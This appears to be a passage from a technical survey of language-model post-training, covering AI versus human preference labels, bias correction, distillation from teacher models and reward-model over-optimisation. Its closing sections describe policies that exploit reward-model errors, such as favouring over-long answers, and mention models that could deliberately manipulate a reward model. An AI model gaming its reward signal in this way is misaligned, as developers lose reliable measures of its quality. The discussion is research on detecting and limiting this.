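However, 88% accuracy is surprisingly high for Reddit summaries, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about them only 73% of the time. This suggests that the human labels in this experiment were unusually consistent, which would make the judge's mistakes easier to find. With ordinary labels, 6% might not be enough.

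The method can also miss consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn this pattern and give those labels large positive differences, so the mistakes end up among the labels that nobody checks. Xu and colleagues do show people a few of the highest-scoring pairs at the start, less than 0.1% of the data. That would catch a judge that had misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a moderate bias.

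### Curating millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applied a similar idea to 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI labels, tested it on human labels, and searched the remaining data for pairs similar to those the model handled poorly.

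If the reward model chose the wrong answer, the search retrieved eight similar pairs. If it chose correctly, the search retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p was the probability the model gave to the human choice. A correct answer with p = 0.9 led to one new pair, and one with p = 0.6 led to four. AI judges then labelled the new pairs.

In the second stage, the team left a pair unchanged if the best reward model agreed with its existing label, and sent most of the others to the AI judges. As another check, they used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels.

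Curation mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve the starting reward model, but 290,000 curated pairs let an 8B reward model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. Many of the pairs rejected in curation had the wrong answer marked as better. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the final 8B model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6.

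The team also tested how much people contributed to the first round. Human filtering raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI labelling. The small gain from AI filtering may be partly due to the judges available in 2025, so newer ones could do better.

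A separate test varied the help that annotators received:

| What the annotators had | Gain in reward model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full set of rules | 3.2 points |

Annotators could ask an AI assistant for help but had to make the final decision themselves. Most of the benefit of human labelling therefore depended on giving people a way to check answers. Someone who skims two answers and picks one may be no more reliable than a good AI judge, so their label may add little even on a hard pair.

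### Correcting the judge's bias

Human labels can also be used to measure a judge's bias, which the developer then subtracts from the training loss. This is an application of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabelled one. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to DPO. If people label a random sample of the pairs, the corrected loss is

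corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss on the sample − human loss on the sample).

"AI loss" is the average DPO loss with the judge's labels, and "human loss" is the same average with people's labels. The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's bias changes the loss. If the answers in the human-labelled sample came from a different model, each pair also needs a weight to make the sample resemble the large set.

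Imagine a dataset where every pair has a long answer and a short one. The judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the long answer in 90% of them. On 500 other pairs, labelled by both people and the judge, people prefer the long answer in 60% and the judge in 88%. If the policy implies a 0.73 probability that the long answer is better, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring the long answer and 1.31 for one favouring the short answer.

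| Labels | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Judge, 10,000 pairs | 0.90 × 0.31 + 0.10 × 1.31 = 0.41 |
| Judge, 500 pairs | 0.88 × 0.31 + 0.12 × 1.31 = 0.43 |
| People, 500 pairs | 0.60 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 1.31 = 0.71 |
| Corrected | 0.41 − (0.43 − 0.71) = 0.69 |

The corrected loss is the same as if the long answer had won 62% of the time, since 0.90 − (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.62. Mixing the 500 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels without a correction would give 89%, which is almost as biased as the judge alone. Xia and colleagues warn that such simple mixing doesn't generally remove the bias.

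Correction doesn't make a poor judge informative, though. With 500 human labels alone, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Adding the AI labels and correcting the estimate reduces this only to about 2.0, assuming that people and the judge disagree only when the judge prefers the long answer. If the judge preferred the long answer 70% of the time, the standard error would fall to about 1.4.

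Xia and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In two of the experiments below, they flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad judge, then supplied the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In the third, a 1.7B model was the judge and a 30B model stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are win rates against reference answers, with the policies generating text nearly deterministically.

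| Task and source of errors | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO with all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap with random flips but only 60% with a real judge. Random flips are an easy test because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. Xia and colleagues didn't compare the method with training on the 20% of correct labels alone, so it's unclear how much the AI labels added.

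Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that methods which remove the bias completely have a limit. The remaining noise depends on the number of human labels, and no quantity of extra AI labels can reduce it below a certain level. They propose applying only part of the correction when human labels are scarce. Ideally, the share to apply is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the judge's bias, S is the noise per human label that AI labels can't remove, and n is the number of human labels. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, then 100 human labels give a = 0.5 and 10,000 give a = 0.99. With an unbiased judge, a is 0 and the AI labels need no correction. Frankel and colleagues estimate the right amount during training, and report better results than earlier correction methods on models of up to 3B parameters.

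Correcting the bias and targeting the judge's mistakes require different samples. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the judge is wrong on 60% of the hard ones but 20% overall, so a developer who measured its errors only on the hard pairs would overcorrect the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier labels, though newer ones relax this assumption. A simple solution is to set aside part of the labelling budget for a random sample and use the remainder on pairs the judge is likely to get wrong.

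### Why mixing did not help Lee and colleagues

Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones did no better than human labels alone. This probably doesn't contradict the case for using human labels selectively. They already had human labels for their data, so AI labels couldn't fill any gaps. They also didn't target the judge's mistakes or correct its bias. Policies trained on either source alone were about equally good at summarising, which left little for a mixture to improve.

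Xu and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries fit this explanation. Win rates differed by less than one point between policies trained on AI labels, on AI labels plus human labels for randomly chosen examples, and on all human labels. On the Anthropic data, where the gap between AI and human labels was 6.5 points, even adding human labels for randomly chosen examples helped. A developer can check whether mixing would help by training one trial policy on AI labels and another on human labels. If the two perform equally well, replacing AI labels with ordinary human ones probably won't help, though more careful labelling may.

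### What the label is for

These methods treat the human label as the right answer and the judge's label as an attempt to match it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that whether this is appropriate depends on why the developer asked a person. Labellers may be extending the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may be giving evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

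Coyne assigns the following questions to these roles. The answers in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Question | Role of the label | Can an AI judge replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extends the designers' views | Yes, if it matches the designers' own labels |
| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence of a fact | Yes, if it is more accurate than the available people |
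| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence of a community's views | Partly, with checks against a representative sample |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority | No |

Much of the labelling behind InstructGPT was meant to apply the designers' preferences to more examples. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. A model judge is a natural substitute for these labellers, because the designers can label some pairs themselves and overrule the judge when it's wrong.

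When a developer uses labels to learn a community's views, disagreement is part of what they want to measure. Filtering out doubtful pairs, as RLTHF does, could remove minority opinions along with the mistakes. Statistical correction fits better because it estimates the share of people who prefer each answer, as long as the human sample represents the community. *Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses a related problem by choosing comparisons for people to label according to how well the result serves several groups with different preferences.

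A judge can't replace authority, however accurate it is, just as a perfect opinion poll can't replace an election. But Coyne argues that a lone labeller has no authority either. Authority requires a random or representative group, and probably a developer that has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Labellers hired through a vendor and selected for agreeing with the researchers don't meet these conditions, so replacing them with a judge loses little authority.

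Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities, such as accuracy, style and offensiveness, but leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. Representative groups can choose principles for a model to apply instead of labelling every pair themselves. Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Anthropic's method, does this with an outside group.

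## Training on a stronger model's answers

A stronger model can judge answers, as in RLAIF, or it can write answers for a smaller model to learn from. Developers call the second approach distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. Both approaches remove human labels, and many recipes combine them, so it is easy to credit one with the other's effect. For example, Zephyr-7B learned from GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's scores, and GPT-4 had written some of the answers it scored.

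People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but having a model compare answers instead of writing them saves little money. For a 100-token question with 400-token answers, at GPT-6 Sol's prices, writing one answer costs about $0.0042, while judging a pair in both orders, with 200 tokens of instructions, costs about $0.0044. A developer who can afford to have a strong model judge answers can therefore usually afford to have it write them.

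### Better answers against AI feedback

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared training on a stronger model's answers with training on AI feedback to see which is more worthwhile. They trained several base models, including Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and models from the Yi and DeepSeek families, on about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public set of chatbot conversations with answers from GPT-3.5.

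Their RLAIF runs used 10% of the prompts for SFT on a teacher's answers. For each of the other prompts, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the newly fine-tuned model, asked GPT-4 or Claude which was better, and trained the model on these preferences with DPO. Their comparison runs used SFT alone, on all the prompts. The smaller SFT set put RLAIF at little disadvantage, since in a test with Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on 10% of them.

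| Answers for SFT | AI feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Win rate up by more than 10 points in some cases |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 feedback, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. AI feedback seemed to work well mainly because a weak model wrote the SFT answers and a strong one judged the pairs. Much of the advantage of AI feedback disappeared when the strong model also wrote the SFT answers.

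This was surprising because the test should have favoured RLAIF. Sharma and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, using the same judge model and prompt that had produced the training labels. But the test may also have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's answers, because language models tend to score writing like their own more highly, and GPT-4 was the judge. Human judges would have helped to separate these effects.

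### A strong judge with weak answers

Sharma and colleagues explain the result by noting that a judge can only choose between the answers it receives. If both are mediocre, GPT-4 picks the better one, and the policy is not trained on the answer GPT-4 would have written itself.

They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers usually ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One policy learned to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learned from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's answers, using the same penalised objective as RLHF. The first policy got a higher average reward, even though the second policy's labels were all correct.

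The penalty formula shows why. Suppose the student is 2,000 times as likely to give a mediocre answer as an excellent one, and the excellent answer scores 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, as in the simulation, training multiplies the excellent answer's probability relative to the mediocre one by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the mediocre answer is still more than 13 times as likely. A smaller β would in theory raise this multiplier, but it would also let the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

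An experiment with real models fits this explanation less well. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two 7B models, so each trained on pairs containing the other's answers.

| Model trained | Win rate with Llama 7B's pairs | Win rate with Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each model scored 2.6 points higher with Mistral's pairs, but this could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The choice of base model made a difference of more than 23 points. If a shortage of good answers had been Llama's only limitation, Mistral's pairs should have helped it more. But Mistral's answers were probably still much worse than GPT-4's, so the experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

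Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human labels. People paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, so RLHF could improve on their demonstrations, as it did for InstructGPT.

### Learning from two weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed that pairs of poor answers can be quite useful to a good model, though they should be nearly useless if the quality of the answers limits what preference training can teach. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on what remained. The scores are averages over eight standard tests.

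| Model | Before | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training both Llama models to imitate weaker models made them worse, but training them to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one made them slightly better.

An experiment with formatting illustrates the mechanism. Before this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

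If both answers in a pair contain the same fault, DPO's effects on that fault roughly cancel, and training acts mainly on the differences between the answers. SFT has no rejected answer to subtract, so it trains the model to copy the faults too. The 81 headings also show that DPO can overshoot, because a pair gives the direction of a change but not how large it should be.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple model that classifies inputs by a weighted sum of their features. The weights form a vector, and accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the ideal one. The cosine of that angle is 0.81 for a student that is 80% accurate, and 0.59 and 0.31 for teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. Imitating the better teacher would pull the student from 0.81 towards 0.59. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse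 one's moves it along the difference between the teachers' vectors, which has a component of 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 in the ideal direction.

The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. With enough features, randomly chosen errors are almost unrelated to the student's own, so they do little harm if training stops early enough. In this example, with more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share errors more often than random vectors do. The proof is therefore stronger evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

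### Weak pairs at full scale

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3. For its original preference data, large models had written the answers and GPT-4o had scored them to produce the labels, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8B starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used one small model to write every chosen answer and an even smaller one to write every rejected answer, without a judge.

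| Preference data | Chosen writer's own average | Student's average | Student's GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The averages cover 11 tests. The best weak pairs matched the original data, and generating answers with a 3B model took about 6% of the computation. The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 from training on that model's original preference data.

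However, the weak models are weaker than the student only on average. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH and the student started at 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The GSM8K results are better evidence that a student can learn from a weaker model. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on that test, almost 10 points below the student, and the student still gained 3.8 points from its pairs.

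Always preferring the larger model's answer worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with this rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and relabelling them with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the rule. The rule is free, but it only works if the larger model is consistently better.

To find out how large a difference is enough, Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved as the average gap between the paired answers' GPT-4o scores rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were so much better than the student's own that pushing down the rejected one suppressed good behaviour. The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to about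 the student's level, but very little above it.

### How the two results fit together

In these experiments, DPO with a 3B model's answers as the chosen ones improved the student more than SFT on a 72B model's answers. The student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already been trained on human-written and GPT-4o answers, so it had less to gain from more SFT. That may explain why the result looks like the reverse of what Sharma and colleagues found. Neither study supports leaving good answers out of training altogether.

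Sharma and colleagues saw almost no benefit from preference training after SFT on GPT-4's answers, while Tülu 3 gained about six points from it in Geng and colleagues' study. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. For example, Geng and colleagues used almost six times as many prompts and tested maths, coding and knowledge as well as chat. No experiment isolates which difference matters. A narrower conclusion from 2024 still holds, which is that a study of AI feedback needs a comparison run with SFT on the judge's own answers. Without one, researchers may credit the labels with an improvement that better answers would have produced.

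### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the simplest form of distillation, called offline distillation, the teacher writes a fixed set of answers before training begins, and the student learns them through SFT. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes how these datasets have grown, from about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples from 2023, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples from 2025. Lambert considers model answers largely preferable to human ones for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale.

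A written answer contains only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. If the developer can read the teacher's probabilities, the student can also learn how likely the alternatives were. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss at each position is

loss = −Σ q(v) · log p(v) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H(q), the teacher's entropy, doesn't depend on the student, so minimising the loss means minimising KL(q ‖ p), which is called the forward KL. SFT on answers sampled from the teacher pursues the same goal with a noisier estimate.

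Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, KL(p ‖ q). Both are zero for a perfect copy, but a small student often can't copy its teacher perfectly, and the two measures then favour different compromises. Suppose the next token can begin one of two good solutions or a bad one:

| | Good start A | Bad start | Good start B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 2% | 49% | – | – |
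| Student that spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student that commits to A | 90% | 2% | 8% | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability widely, because it penalises missing anything the teacher might do. That student makes a bad start a third of the time. The reverse KL is lower for the student that commits to one good solution, because it penalises doing what the teacher rarely would. Researchers call this mode-seeking, and it makes the student's outputs less varied.

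### Scoring the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation uses the reverse KL on text that the student generates. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher, without generating any text itself, computes the probability of each token in the answer given the prompt and the preceding tokens.

The training rule follows from the definition. At one position, the reverse KL is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · [log p(v) − log q(v)].

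Each term is weighted by p(v), so the sum is the average of the bracket over tokens sampled from the student. One sampled token therefore gives an unbiased estimate, though a noisy one. To reduce the KL, training follows its negative gradient. Differentiating the product gives one part with the gradient of p(v) and another with the gradient of log p(v). The second part adds up to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Replacing ∇p(v) with the equivalent p(v) · ∇log p(v) in what remains gives

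−∇KL = average over sampled tokens of [log q(v) − log p(v)] · ∇log p(v).

The gradient ∇log p(v) is the direction that makes token v more likely, so the bracket acts as an advantage, just like the group-relative score in GRPO:

advantage = log p(teacher) − log p(student).

This treats the earlier text as fixed and ignores the token's effect on later tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from an AI company that sells a training service, found no benefit in practice from accounting for that effect.

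In an invented example, the student answers "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" with "First, add 2 and 3 to get 5. Then 5 × 4 = 20."

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.40 | 0.05 | log(0.05 / 0.40) = −2.08 |
| "5" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "20" | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

The penalty falls on "add", where the solution went wrong. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because 20 is the right product of 5 and 4. GRPO with a final-answer check would have given every token the same advantage. If the student had written "multiply", which had a probability of 0.60 under the student and 0.95 under the teacher, that token's advantage would have been +0.46. Over many attempts, the average advantage at this position is 0.40 × (−2.08) + 0.60 × 0.46 = −0.56, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

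Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer. A 4B Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, when the answer depended on the cubes melting. Its 235B teacher penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer.

The most common method uses only the sampled token, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Some developers instead compare the student's few most likely tokens or the whole vocabulary, which gives a less noisy signal. But *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that a full set of teacher probabilities takes a lot of memory and network traffic. Reading one number per token avoids most of that load.

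### Why small mistakes grow

A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. Once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have, the text it has to continue is unlike its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

If the student can't recover from a mistake, the number of bad tokens grows faster than the length of the answer. Suppose it makes a mistake once in every 10,000 tokens and never recovers. An answer of 1,000 tokens will contain about 48 bad tokens on average, and one of 2,000 tokens will contain about 187, nearly four times as many. If the student has learned to recover within five tokens, the same answers will contain only about 0.5 and 1 bad tokens, so the number only doubles when the length does.

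This simplifies an older result about training agents by imitation. Total error can grow with the square of the number of steps, or only in proportion to that number if a teacher corrects the agent in situations the agent itself reaches. Lambert warns that the mathematics doesn't transfer exactly to language models and is better taken as an analogy. The analogy suggests that on-policy training should matter most for long answers, including the thousands of tokens that reasoning models write before they reply.

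Training on the student's own text doesn't help if the method is plain SFT. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, it got worse at following instructions. Geng and colleagues saw a similar 1.2-point drop after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, so the model drifts away from the one that wrote the data. On-policy distillation counters this drift because the student writes new answers as it changes and is always trained towards the same fixed teacher.

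### What it saves

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more teacher answers instead would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as the distillation. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate those answers. Both figures come from extrapolating the trend from 400,000 prompts to 2 million, since nobody ran the larger experiment.

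The successful run used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it did slightly better than Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B is the finished version of the student's base model, so a teacher can be stronger through training alone. The student also started with much in common with its teacher, which probably made learning easier.

In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then taught a fresh copy of the base model to match the result in fewer than 10 steps. It estimates that the second method took 50 to 100 times less computation, but a developer can only use it this way after someone has done the reinforcement learning. The company describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, and says a student model can skip most of that search once the strategies have been found.

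Distillation can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model using ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

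The teacher's scores are harder to exploit than a reward model's, because a student can only score well by writing what the teacher would probably write. The company calls the scores "unhackable" for this reason, but a student can still score well by repeating the teacher's mistakes.

On-policy distillation also limits the choice of teacher. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which rules out commercial models that return only the text they generate. Teacher and student usually need the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A small open group can buy answers or verdicts from almost any model, but for on-policy distillation it normally has to pick a teacher from the student's model family.

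### What developers of small open models disclose

Qwen3 is the clearest published case of a company training its large and small models differently. After pretraining, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its two flagship models in four stages and the smaller ones, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, mainly by distillation from the flagships.

| Source of training signal | Flagships (32B and 235B) | Smaller models (0.6B to 14B) |
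|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers | Reasoning examples from an earlier model, QwQ-32B | Answers from larger teachers |
| Teacher's probabilities | Not used | On-policy distillation from a flagship |
| AI scores | Qwen2.5-72B compares answers with a reference | Only through the teacher |
| Verifiable rewards | 3,995 reasoning problems, plus checks of format and instructions | Only through the teacher |
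| Human labels | Preference data for a reward model, and checks on problems QwQ-32B kept failing | Only through the teacher |

The smaller models needed no new preference labels, but human preferences still affected them because they learned to imitate the flagships, which were trained using a reward model built from human preference data. One set of human labels can therefore serve a whole family of models, which makes the labelling cost per model much lower.

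The report also compares distillation with reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B, in figures that Thinking Machines reproduces.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time, not counting the time used to train the teacher. The Qwen team also found that distillation improved the student's chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, so the mode-seeking loss did not stop the student from finding more solutions. These runs compare ways of training the student, so they don't show how much the teacher's human labels contributed. Alibaba kept the same two phases for the lightweight versions of its next vision models, according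 to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

Other developers of small models still train on preference pairs. Lambert names Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 as models that use DPO. In Tülu 3's 8B recipe, people and GPT-4o wrote answers for SFT, and GPT-4o supplied the preference scores. NVIDIA has kept more human input. Its recipes, including Nemotron Nano 3's, use online training with a mixture of AI feedback and human preference data from Scale AI, according to Lambert.

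By 2026, on-policy distillation had spread to large models. Lambert lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. Xiaomi and DeepSeek used several teachers. Separate teams can each train a specialist model, for example in maths or coding, and one student learns from all of them. The weight on each teacher depends on the prompt.

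A model can act as its own teacher if it gets extra information. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question, and the same model then scores that answer with a hint or a correct solution added to its prompt. Cursor used a version of this for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judge looked for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found a bug. The model then learned to match the probabilities it gave with the hint in its prompt. This removes the need for a stronger model, but a judge, a software test or a person still has to supply a correct hint.

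## How a judge's errors affect training and testing

Random labelling mistakes mostly cancel out over many labels, but a policy learns the judge's systematic mistakes. If a similar judge then grades the policy, those mistakes can also raise its test score.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 on the reward model's scale, so careful labellers choose A in σ(0.5) = 62% of comparisons. If 20% of the labels then flip at random, A's share falls to

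0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.57.

Now suppose that no labels flip, but B is 100 words longer and the judge adds a bonus of 0.8 for this. B then leads by 0.3, and A wins only σ(−0.3) = 43% of the time. A single label tells us little in either case, but the results diverge as similar comparisons accumulate:

| Number of similar comparisons | Chance that most favour A, with random flips | Chance that most favour A, with the length bonus |
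|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 25 | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 1,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on the flipped labels will almost certainly rank A higher, and one trained on the biased labels will almost certainly rank B higher.

Random errors still increase the number of labels needed. In this example, a developer needs nearly three times as many to be equally sure that A is better.

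Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can also turn a slight majority in the labels into a strong preference. At a KL penalty of β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.3/0.05), or about 400. A judge that picks the longer answer 57% of the time can therefore produce a policy that almost always writes long answers.

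### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 family. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as a "gold" standard to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these, then used PPO to optimise a 1.2B policy against each reward model.

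The smaller reward model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are fitted constants. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1).

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL of about 20), where the policy has gained 1.8 points. Beyond d = 12.2, the policy is worse than before training.

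Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example doubles the KL at the peak to 41 and raises the best score to 2.2. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same labels gave none of the large improvement that came from using four times as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

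A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between the two reward models' scores was also about the same, so the larger policy didn't exploit the errors more. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. In their experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

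The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as better, so none of its labels were random mistakes. Over-optimisation still happened, because the smaller reward models had to extrapolate to answers unlike those they had trained on.

Random noise in the scores wouldn't usually cause such a decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 points above average. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves expected quality, but by less than the increase in score. A decline suggests a systematic error, such as a reward model that learned to favour longer answers when they were better and kept favouring them when they became far too long.

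Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimisation can begin before a model has gone through its preference data once.

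### Newer tests with AI labels

Collecting fresh labels should help, since the reward model is then trained on the answers the policy now gives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of fresh labels with a 410M policy. A 7B reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and the reward models trained on them had 70M or 160M parameters.

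Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, but a small amount remained after the fourth. Most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the SFT model was the safest choice, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

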